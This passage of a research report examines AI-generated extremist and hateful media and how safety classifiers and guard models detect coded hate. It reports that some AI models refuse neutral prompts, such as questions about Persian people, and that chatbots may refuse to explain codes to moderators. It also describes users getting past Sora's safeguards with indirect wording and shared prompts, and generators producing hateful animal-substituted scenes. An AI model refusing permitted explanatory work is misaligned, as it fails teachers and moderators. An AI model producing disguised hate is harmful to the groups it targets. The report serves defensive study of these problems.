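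Many of these videos come from Viggle AI, an app that animates a still photograph, for instance to make the person in it dance. Lucini (2026), in *An 'Ode to Violence'*, found Viggle videos of dancing attackers among far-right users, jihadist supporters and online fans of serial killers and school shooters. The makers often added the death toll and sometimes an emoji for the victims' religion, and many of the videos ended up on TikTok. A user who uploads a photograph and picks a dance may not need to write a prompt. To stop such a video, a safeguard would have to recognise the attacker's face or the place shown.

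Others borrow popular AI formats. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes how jihadist supporters adapt mainstream templates for dance videos, fan edits and cartoons. Pugnana's *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (2026) documents TikTok videos in which cartoon vegetables re-enact Islamic State propaganda, under hashtags that the group's supporters use. Pugnana does not think committed supporters made these videos. Pugnana suggests that their innocent look may help them get past moderation, but did not test this.

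*Close to the Edge*, a 2026 report by the online network analysis company Graphika, provides the most direct evidence that coded wording matters. From November 2025, Graphika monitored fringe communities that glorify mass killers. Their members relied heavily on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make lifelike videos of school shooters and other attackers. To get past Sora's safeguards, they described people, weapons and violent acts indirectly or used harmless stand-ins, and they shared prompts and advice in TikTok comments.

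Graphika also describes a Russian video series that seems to show adversarial drift. Early videos showed popular streamers attacking migrants, while later ones replaced the attacks with friendly gestures. Graphika thinks the makers probably wanted to evade moderation and make light of the violence.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. Some users had already begun making similar videos with other generators, including Kling AI, PixVerse AI and Google's Veo 3. Even if one company's safeguards learn a code, users can try the same code on another company's generator.

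People share the prompts that worked, so the report can't show how often Sora refused. Much of the other material needed no code. Lucini found jihadist videos on Viggle by searching for attackers' names and Islamic State keywords. GNET reports that a video pairing wartime footage with an AI-voiced Hitler speech drew nearly eight million views on X and was still online in October 2025. Catching these videos would not have required better knowledge of codes.

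For its report *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts, of which platforms removed 63.5%. The posts that stayed online typically relied on coded language, humour or stereotypes. But removal rates ranged from 88% on TikTok to 20% on X, so a platform's rules and its willingness to enforce them may matter at least as much as coded language.

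### Tests of video generators and chatbots

The ADL tested four video generators between August and October 2025, using 50 prompts that ranged from dog whistles to open references to extremist groups. According to the ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, Sora 2 refused 30 of the prompts, Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two and the original Sora refused none. The generators produced a video in 158 of 200 attempts (79%).

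The ADL does not give separate rates for open and coded prompts, so these results can't show how much the coding helped. One video suggests that Sora 2 mistook a code for an ordinary number. The model made a cartoon about a number that is also the name of a violent online network, and added unrequested dialogue calling it a lucky number.

Sora 2 also had an advantage over the other generators, because the ADL had tested the original Sora earlier in 2025 and shared prompts with OpenAI. Sora 2 refused several of those prompts, an encouraging result that suggests a company can act within months of receiving examples. But Sora 2's 60% refusal rate may be higher than it would be for codes OpenAI had not seen.

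Tests of chatbots have mostly covered extremism in general. In January, ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) introduced an index of six models based on more than 25,000 chats. Anthropic's Claude did best. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that the other scores ranged from 57 for ChatGPT to 21 for Grok, and that all six models did worst on extremist material. When shown a picture of a magazine cover with an antisemitic conspiracy theory on it, models in many cases supplied talking points supporting the theory. The cover stated the theory in plain words, so these failures were not caused by coded language.

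A request can also be dangerous without coded language. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) describes a test of 17 open models. When the ADL's researchers asked for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops, which would be unremarkable as separate requests, the models gave sensitive details in 44% of cases.

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) examined about 1,800 replies from ten chatbots to prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots was high risk, compared with 162 out of 180 from Arya, a chatbot run by the social network Gab. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose during conversations, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. A longer conversation gives a model more context for interpreting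 a coded remark, but these results suggest that models don't necessarily use that context to become more careful.

Someone who wants hateful text has little need to disguise a request if Arya will answer an undisguised one. People who want hateful images can similarly turn to open models. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that all five open models it tested could readily produce violent and stereotyped pictures. Some were community versions designed to bypass content restrictions. Recognising codes therefore mainly helps companies that already refuse undisguised requests.

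### Hateful scenes with animal characters

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators would produce hateful scenes in which animals or toys took the place of people. Nazi propaganda used this kind of disguise long before AI, drawing Jews as rats and octopuses, and AI-generated videos on TikTok have used apes to mock Black people.

The researchers collected 792 images from /pol/ in March 2026 and kept the 35 that two annotators agreed were hateful and could describe as a scene. They then wrote descriptions of these scenes in English and Chinese, with five different characters in place of the people. For two other tasks, they used 30 hateful pictures from Wikimedia Commons. In one, a model had to replace the people with characters. In the other, it had to do the same and then change the characters' poses in response to a second request.

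The generators returned an image for 92.1% of the 14,250 planned requests, and annotators judged 95.9% of those images hateful. The table shows the share of requests that led to a hateful image.

| Generator | From a description | Editing a picture | Two-step editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.6% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97.2% | 84.0% | 81.1% |
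| Seedream 5.0 | 98.7% | 87.3% | Not tested |
| Open models (range) | 94.0–99.3% | 80.0–88.0% | Not tested |

GPT Image 2 was the most cautious, but every image it made from a description was hateful. It returned an image for 56% of the English descriptions and 77% of the Chinese ones. Both sets described the same scenes, so its safeguards probably depended on the wording of the request as well as the picture.

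The editing results are harder to excuse because the user had already uploaded a hateful picture of people. A safeguard could have stopped the request by checking that picture, without having to recognise any animal as a stand-in.

The 95.9% may overstate how many viewers would see the hatred, because the annotators had seen the original scenes with human subjects before they judged the new versions. They had to find hateful cues in the new image itself, but someone who had never seen the original might miss them. Extremists who know the stereotype would probably recognise it.

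Chu and colleagues then tested five detectors on 4,370 of the hateful images. GPT-5.5 caught 73.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%, the older classifier Q16 57.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5% and the open guard model LlavaGuard 28.0%. None of the five caught the remaining 10.4% of the images. The researchers examined pairs of images that Q16 had judged differently and found that it relied on exaggerated human facial features, which mattered much less once an animal had replaced the person. The animals were not the only difficulty, since two commercial moderation services had already failed to detect any of the 30 original pictures of people.

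The study also tested two remedies. One converts the characters back into people before classifying the image, and the other trains a detector on hateful images with non-human characters. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless images, the remedies reached F1 scores of 0.962 and 0.979, respectively, compared with 0.864 for the best existing detector.

Converting characters back into people seems the more promising way to handle changing codes, because it should matter little which animal people choose next. It would help less with the vegetable videos, where a model would also have to recognise the propaganda they imitate. False alarms would remain a problem. If the trained detector's precision and recall were both 97.9%, it would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless images. On a service where one image in 100 was hateful, only about a third of the detector's flags would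 be correct.

### Refusing harmless requests

A generator can also refuse too much. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generation, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of prompts about religion. The model repeatedly refused some neutral prompts, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests.

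These figures seem inconsistent with the *AnimalFarm* results. GPT Image 2 returned no image for a third of the hateful descriptions in *AnimalFarm* but for almost none of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. Nano Banana 2 appears to be the model that Chu and colleagues call Gemini 3.1 Flash, which returned no image for only 2.4% of their hateful descriptions. If so, Google's safeguard may react strongly to the name of an ethnic or religious group but barely react to a hateful scene that names no group. Such a safeguard would handle coded material badly, because it would block people who write openly about a group and let through people who disguise what they mean. The two studies used different prompts and possibly different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

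Chatbots may also refuse to tell teachers, researchers and moderators what a code means, because the question may contain a slur or an extremist slogan. None of these tests measured how often that happens. The closest evidence comes from the studies of vocabulary and memes. Llama 3.3 occasionally refused to define hateful incel and Stormfront terms, and GPT-4o mini gave no verdict on about 30% of memes. Both were older models, and neither study used ordinary questions from teachers.

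There is a strong case for answering questions about what extremist codes mean. An extremist who uses 88 already knows its meaning, and anyone can look it up in the ADL's database, so a refusal mostly hinders people who want to recognise it. Providing a new code that moderators don't yet know, however, would help someone evade them. A chatbot can usually tell from the request whether the user wants an explanation or something to use, even without knowing who is asking.

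Some questions will still be ambiguous, such as when a teenager who has seen a code on TikTok asks whether it is true. If a chatbot refuses to answer, the teenager is left to ask in the comments, where people who use the code may reply. Dukić and colleagues found that more than half of the mainstream models they tested gave responses that clearly challenged or redirected harmful ideas. A chatbot could do the same by explaining what the code means and why the claim behind it is false.

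### Testing for codes and sharing them

In October 2026 Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), who also wrote VOX-Pol's account of jihadist and far-right images, published recommendations in the second part of *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*. They want developers to replace general tests for "violent extremist content" with tests that reflect how each movement uses language, symbols and imagery. A model could do well on a general test by refusing open praise of terrorism and still fail to recognise a particular group's symbols.

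Existing tests don't always fill this gap. *ExtremeAIGC* (2025), for example, contains 3,141 generated images based on 29 extremist events from the past 200 years. It can test whether a model recognises material about well-known attacks, but not a symbol that a group adopted last month. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark of simulated conversations, which experts on violent extremism will review. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that it will cover longer conversations, which few earlier studies have examined.

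Czerwinsky and Macdonald also ask developers to describe such tests in their transparency reports and system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety. Developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so outsiders often have little evidence to judge them by. Separate scores for open hatred, long-established codes and codes that appeared after the model's training data ended would help much more than a single score for hateful content. Together with the rate at which the model refused harmless uses of the same symbols, they would show whether a developer was keeping up. A company could publish all these figures without revealing the test prompts.

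Their proposal to set up channels for AI companies, social platforms and outside researchers to warn one another could do the most to shorten the delay in discovering coded requests. TikTok can read the comments in which users trade prompts for a video generator, while the generator's owner can examine the prompts and uploaded pictures. If TikTok passed on what it found, the owner could look for similar requests before the method spread. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, set up a group for sharing such information in early 2026. The ADL's exchange with OpenAI suggests that outside experts can help too. The ADL also recommends that companies hire specialists, because engineers may not know obscure extremist terms.

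Sharing would work less well if smaller video apps didn't take part, since users who can't get a video from one generator can try another. It also wouldn't settle how companies should respond to each code. Czerwinsky and Macdonald point out that much AI-generated extremist material falls below the thresholds in current rules, which focus on open propaganda, incitement and attack planning. A company might learn that fans of a mass murderer are requesting videos of him riding a child's pink bicycle and still have no rule against making them.

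## Safety classifiers that lose accuracy after deployment

Once a company learns of a code and bans it, the company can train a safety classifier to detect it. The classifier may work well at release but much less well a year later, even if nobody has changed it.

### Why classifiers decay

One reason classifiers lose accuracy after deployment is that words gain new meanings. "Gammon" originally meant ham but later also became a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models rely too much on the older meaning because it appears more often in their training data. A classifier that does this will treat the insult as a remark about food.

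A classifier can also lose accuracy when the company updates another model that it depends on. Many classifiers are small models that rely on a larger one to turn each post into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifier learns to tell the embeddings of hateful posts from the rest. After an update to the larger model, the same post gets different numbers, and the classifier may no longer classify the post correctly.

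The rule can also change while the posts stay the same. When Meta extended its hate-speech policy in July 2024 to cover "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew", posts it had previously allowed became violations. A classifier trained on the old decisions would have kept allowing them. For *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, collected 50,000 of its posts about hostility between men and women. After a policy change, 10,000 of those posts needed a different label.

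Each of these changes affects the old training data differently. When the language changes, the old labels are still right, but the data lack examples of the new uses. After a model update, the company can keep its labelled posts and only has to recompute their embeddings. When the rule changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and retraining on them would teach the classifier the old rule.

### Training on one period and testing on another

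Most of the evidence about changing language comes from experiments that train a classifier on posts from one period and test it on posts from another. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), Jin, Mu and colleagues did this with five collections in four languages. For each collection, they trained one model on a random 70% of the posts and tested it on a random 15%, and trained another on the earliest 70% and tested it on the latest 15%. The table shows macro-F1 for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models.

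| Collection | Period covered | Random split | Split by date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | 0.169 |
| Italian, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.008 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.007 |
| English, abuse in general | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

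Time alone doesn't explain the losses, since the Chinese collection covers by far the longest period and classifiers lost almost no accuracy on it. Jin and colleagues suggest that its posts, which are all about sexism, cover fewer topics, and that these may change less.

In the collection with the largest loss, recall fell much more than precision, so the model probably missed a lot of abuse. OpenAssistant, a model that Jin and colleagues had not trained on this collection, scored higher on the latest posts (0.71) than on the random sample (0.64), so the loss was not simply due to the later posts being harder.

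*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) used the same English collection, so its result is not fully independent. Accuracy at identifying hateful tweets was 4.5 points lower on average when the training data included no tweets from the test period. The loss was 0.8 points for identifying a tweet's topic, and there was no loss for judging whether its tone was positive. All the models had also learned from general text written after the test period, but this did not prevent the loss. However, the share of hateful tweets differed between the two training sets, and the gap shrank when the researchers made the shares equal.

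The collection includes sexist tweets about a television cooking contest. A classifier could learn to associate the programme's hashtag with abuse, which would stop helping once people talked about something else. Some of the measured decay may therefore reflect changes of topic rather than new code words.

Newer studies also report large drops, but part of each drop has another explanation. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, without further training, on Reddit posts from each year from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The share of hateful posts also seems to have fallen. One small model caught no hateful posts, and its scores on the harmless ones imply that about half the posts were hateful in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in both years, the smaller share of hateful posts alone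 would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63.

A second experiment in the same study tested new words more directly by replacing a word in each of 341 sentences with a newer one that preserved the meaning. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9.4% of the sentences. Many of the new words were everyday coinages such as "doomscrolling", so the result shows that unfamiliar wording can change a model's classification even when it has nothing to do with hate.

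In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) collected 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 for each year from 2013 to 2022. The table shows F1 scores for GPT-5 without further training and for two versions of Llama 3 trained on Persian tweets.

| Year of test tweets | GPT-5 | Llama 3 trained on 2020–23 | Llama 3 trained on all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
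| 2015 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 2021 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2022 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The version trained on tweets from 2020–23 did far worse on the oldest tweets than on recent ones. But GPT-5 also did poorly on the oldest tweets, and including them in Llama 3's training raised its scores by only 0.06 to 0.12. The early years contained less hate and a more varied vocabulary, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The test also used tweets older than the training data, while a deployed classifier has to judge newer posts.

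The version trained on all ten years scored well on explicit hate but caught under 4% of the implicit kind. For example, it missed a tweet asking "British-bred mullahs" what colour of rope they would prefer, a veiled call to hang them. Only 7% of the hateful tweets in the test were implicit, but the failure is too large to be due to chance. Recent training data may slow a classifier's decline without making it good at detecting coded hate.

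### A small classifier on changed embeddings

The main evidence on the effect of a model update is a simulation from March 2026. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of news-site comments, half of them toxic. They simulated an update by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. It fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing, at a noise level that the paper describes as 2%. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 80%. A team that monitored only confidence could easily have missed the drop in performance.

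The noise is much larger than "2%" suggests, at least in the paper's main formula, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the roughly 900 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The noise then has a length of about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6, more than half that of the embedding, so it isn't surprising that a classifier fails after such a change. The experiment also included no real updates, which the paper's appendix notes may behave differently.

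Testing a classifier whenever the model beneath it changes is still sensible. This kind of accuracy loss is the easiest to prevent, because a company that runs both knows in advance when the model will be updated. It can run its old labelled posts through the new model, retrain the small classifier on the results and check it before release.

### An alarm that needs no labels

Language changes without notice. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 80% as a result, it keeps producing scores as usual, and nobody can see that more of them are wrong until people label some recent posts, which may take days or weeks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) examines whether the scores themselves can be used to detect such a drop earlier.

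The main method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores from normal traffic. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 60% of the latest 100 are (both figures are invented). The gap at that point is 0.35, so D is at least 0.35. The program recalculates D after every new request and raises an alarm when D passes a threshold.

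Leong ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at a value that about 97% of these maxima did not exceed. In later checks, between 2.0% and 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. Even 2% would be too many for a service that handles one million requests a day, which is equivalent to 2,000 such streams and would produce about 40 false alarms. The company would have to set the threshold on much longer streams or test only a sample of its traffic.

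The reference scores also have to come from prompts that resemble the real traffic. When Leong mixed in harmless code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a similar mixture.

Leong also tried a test that works like a series of bets. For each new score, it calculates p, which is small if the score would be unusual in the reference set, and multiplies an imaginary stake by 0.3 × p^(−0.7). A score with p = 0.5 roughly halves the stake, while one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by about 7.5. The program starts a new stake at each request, keeps the latest 50 running and raises an alarm when one has grown about a thousandfold, so four scores in a row with p = 0.01 would trigger it. The test raised false alarms in at most 1% of the harmless streams. It detected every change for two small classifiers,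 but only 57 to 77% of changes for the larger guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

For the main results, Leong ran 800 trials of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with these four classifiers. Each trial fed a classifier 500 harmless prompts, then 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or text in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. In 86.8% of the trials, the test raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel stream of harmless prompts. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

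These results are good, but the change was very large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The alarm would also go off if the classifier correctly gave the new prompts high scores. Leong therefore describes the trials as measuring a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Someone would still have to read recent posts to find out whether the classifier was making more mistakes.

### What the system does after an alarm

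In the meantime, a method called conformal adaptation tries to keep the classifier's answers dependable without new labels. When the classifier is unsure, it can return both "harmful" and "harmless" so that a person can decide. The developer uses labelled examples to set a certainty threshold at which the returned labels should include the correct one 90% of the time, a percentage called coverage. After an alarm, the method recalculates the threshold, giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new traffic.

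In Leong's tests, the basic version often failed. When known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) replaced harmless prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to about 55%, and reweighting hardly helped. Llama Guard's embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, enough for the program to separate the old examples from the new traffic perfectly, so it gave no old example more weight than the others. After Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers, coverage recovered to 88.5%.

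High coverage does not guarantee accuracy, though, because a classifier that returned both labels for every post would have 100% coverage and leave every decision to human reviewers. Leong did not measure how often the adapted classifiers returned both labels, so it is unclear how much work the recovery left to reviewers.

### Why a rare code may not set off the alarm

If one post in 1,000 contains a new code, those posts can change the share of scores below any given value by at most 0.001. That is far below the alarm thresholds in two of Leong's tests, which were 0.19 and 0.29. Most windows of 100 posts would not contain the code.

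In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed about 20% of the traffic to change to detect the change in at least 80% of runs. Slower tests that add up small deviations needed only 4%, but took about 930 requests. Even 4% is 40 times the code's share of traffic in this example. The slower tests' false alarm rate is also uncertain. When Leong tried one of them on mixed harmless traffic, it set off false alarms in every stream in one run and in under 7% of streams in another.

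A new code can also escape notice if the classifier wrongly gives it the same low score as an ordinary remark, because the scores then won't change however popular the code becomes. Leong found a similar effect with 22 attack prompts that one classifier wrongly scored as safe. The monitor for that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

Monitoring smaller streams of posts would make rare codes easier to detect. A code that appears in one post in 1,000 across a platform might appear in a quarter of the comments under one video. But if the classifier gives those comments low scores, reviewers will discover the problem only by labeling comments themselves. A random sample of posts would include too few uses of the code, so reviewers should sample from places where an unfamiliar word is becoming more common.

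### Retraining, new examples and retrieval

Once people have found and labelled some uses of a code, a company can retrain the classifier, add a few examples to a model's prompt, or keep a library from which the system retrieves examples similar to each new post.

| Repair | Delay once labelled examples exist | Main cost | Risk to old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Days to weeks | Gathering enough data and testing the new version | High if new data replace the old |
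| A few examples in the prompt | Time to edit and test the prompt | Longer prompts for every request | Low, but examples can skew other verdicts |
| Retrieval from a library | Minutes to hours | Maintaining and searching the library | Low, but outdated examples can mislead |

The delays for retraining and retrieval are estimates from *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a retrieval system built at Meta. The team trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters in under 3.5 hours of processor time, so computing accounts for little of the retraining delay. Most of the work is collecting posts, labelling them and running experiments.

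A few hundred recent examples can noticeably improve a classifier's accuracy. Ushio and Camacho-Collados kept the training set at 2,318 tweets but drew about a third from the newer period, which recovered the 4.5 points of accuracy lost by training only on older data. Jin and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues of Italian tweets, in which using training data from closer to the test period helped greatly but adding more data did not.

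Old data can still help when there is little new data. In the Persian study, Llama 3 scored 0.79 on tweets from 2022 after training on about 800 tweets from that year alone, and 0.90 after training on tweets from all ten years.

Keeping old examples also protects against "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at earlier tasks as it learns a new one. A classifier that learns this month's altered spellings could lose its ability to recognise last year's. To address this, *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of replay, storing some earlier posts and training the updated classifier to represent them much as the old version did. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (2025) also uses replay, and adds outside knowledge to vary the stored examples. Replay suits changing language, but if the company changed its rules, it would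 have to correct the stored labels before using them.

Putting new examples in a prompt avoids forgetting because the model itself doesn't change. In the study of incel terms, example posts roughly doubled the share of correct definitions but made most models flag ordinary words more often. A prompt also has limited room, so someone has to choose which examples to include.

The system built by Chen and colleagues automatically retrieves the two safe and two unsafe examples most similar to each request and passes them to a language model, which classifies the request. They tested it on a collection of image-generation prompts unlike its training data. Adding about 1,700 examples from that collection and a similar one for it to retrieve, without retraining, raised the area under the precision–recall curve (where 1 is perfect) from 0.229 to 0.791.

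This is a large gain, but the test was easier than finding a new code. The added examples came from the same collections as the test prompts. In the main collection, the safe examples were all captions of ordinary photographs, while the unsafe ones came from a separate set of prompts. The system could therefore have learned to recognise the style of each source. Coded posts are harder to detect because they often look like the harmless posts around them.

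Lu and colleagues use retrieval to handle policy changes. Their system summarises each post, keeps its most suspicious phrases and retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. Moderators apply a new policy by changing the labels in the library, without changing the models. The best results for any risk level were a precision of 86.8% and a recall of 90.1%. Using a guard model with a written policy in its prompt is another way to change a rule without retraining.

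The library needs upkeep. If a revision affected the same share of the library's cases as of the 50,000 collected posts, moderators would have to correct 8,000 labels, unless they could change whole groups at once. The system also depends on a frozen embedding model. Freezing the model prevents decay from model updates, but it also prevents the model from learning new words.

When no stored case is similar enough to a post, the system sends the post to a human reviewer. This is a useful precaution against invented words and unfamiliar memes. A dog whistle could still get through, because the post may closely resemble dozens of stored harmless cases, which would lead the system to allow it.

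## Guard models that follow a written policy, tested on reclaimed slurs

A moderator can describe a new code in one sentence of a guard model's written policy instead of adding examples to a library. The rule could take effect the same day, but it helps only if the model applies it to the right posts.

### From toxicity scores to written policies

For most of the past decade, many publishers and researchers relied on Perspective API, a classifier whose rules they could not edit. Jigsaw, whose Conversation AI software had provoked Operation Google, launched it in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably drive others out of a conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the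 New York Times used it.

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it or whom it addresses. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it overrates the toxicity of reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection, and misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to understand. Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users keep the old version. When other researchers later rescored a standard set of prompts, the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. Updates made sense because slurs and codes change, but a platform whose scores fell could not tell whether its users had become politer or the model had changed.

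Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Guard models are the obvious alternative. Hartmann and colleagues warn that with them, whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as toxic, and that people keep no better records of changes to prompts than Jigsaw kept of changes to its model.

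### How one guard model takes its policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that anyone can download. The model takes a developer's written policy and the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. With the new model, a developer could write a policy that flags 88 as a Nazi salute but allows it in birth years, racing numbers and radio sign-offs. OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that are new or changing, and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier, and both conditions apply to a new code.

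In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version of the model scored 46.3% on a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer only if it was right under all of them. The general model it came from scored 32.5%. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model handles only text, but newer guard models, such as the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), accept custom policies for images too.

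This kind of reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. To reduce this in areas such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier and passes on only the content it selects. With coded language, this could defeat the purpose of the written policy. The new sentence doesn't change what the small classifier selects, so the classifier may discard the posts that the sentence describes. A company could avoid this by sending every post that contains a listed code straight to the guard model.

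### Whether models apply the policy they receive

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the social network Bluesky's moderation policy, which is roughly 3,000 words long. The table shows results for 1,000 random posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% to break the rules.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
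| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

General models did better than the specialised guard models. Llama Guard 4 improved when it received Bluesky's policy but stayed well behind Llama 4, the model it came from. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to update a guard model by adding a sentence to its policy. Shieldstral flagged about a third of all the random posts, which is more surprising because Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026, *Shieldstral*) designed it to adapt to different policies.

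Detailed rules did help the general models, roughly halving the share of posts they flagged compared with short label descriptions and bringing it closer to the human rate. But only about 27 of the random posts broke a rule, so small differences in recall mean little. Most of Bluesky's labels cover sexual content, gore and self-harm, so the test provides little evidence about hateful codes.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tested whether a policy can change a model's default decisions. They had Llama 3.1 sort 500 posts without a policy, then gave it a strict policy against slurs and offensive language. The model changed its decision on 48% of the 127 posts it had first allowed. Barreto and colleagues count the other 52% as resistance to the policy.

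That reading is doubtful. The results for each type of post imply that 99 of the 127 posts were neither hateful nor offensive, so they should have stayed up even under a strict policy. Only the verdicts on the other 28 should have changed. Since Llama changed about 61 verdicts, it must have started removing at least 33 harmless posts. The policy did affect Llama's decisions, but Llama applied it too broadly.

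### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs test whether a model can apply a rule to some uses of a word but not others. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective as a baseline.

The data consist of 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. Nearly half came from Twitter. Almost all the others came from DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers, so the texts are less typical of social media than they may seem.

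The community judgments come from Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of incel vocabulary. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six to nine of them judged each slur. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the targeted group, then say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as "reclaimed" and "neither" as derogatory, and used the majority verdict.

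The audit has five layers. For the policy layer, Chance and Chang checked how each system's rules treat reclaimed words. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which should exclude friendly uses, yet the model often flagged them. The decision layer compares each system's verdicts with the community's. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

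The guard models agreed poorly with the majority overall, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They did best on the slur against women and worst on the slur against Black people, where nearly every score was negative.

These low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because the annotators barely agreed on whether a use was reclaimed. Their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against gay people and −0.03 for the one against Black people. With so few annotators, replacing one could have reversed many of the majority verdicts, and no model could reliably match such labels.

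### What the added definitions changed

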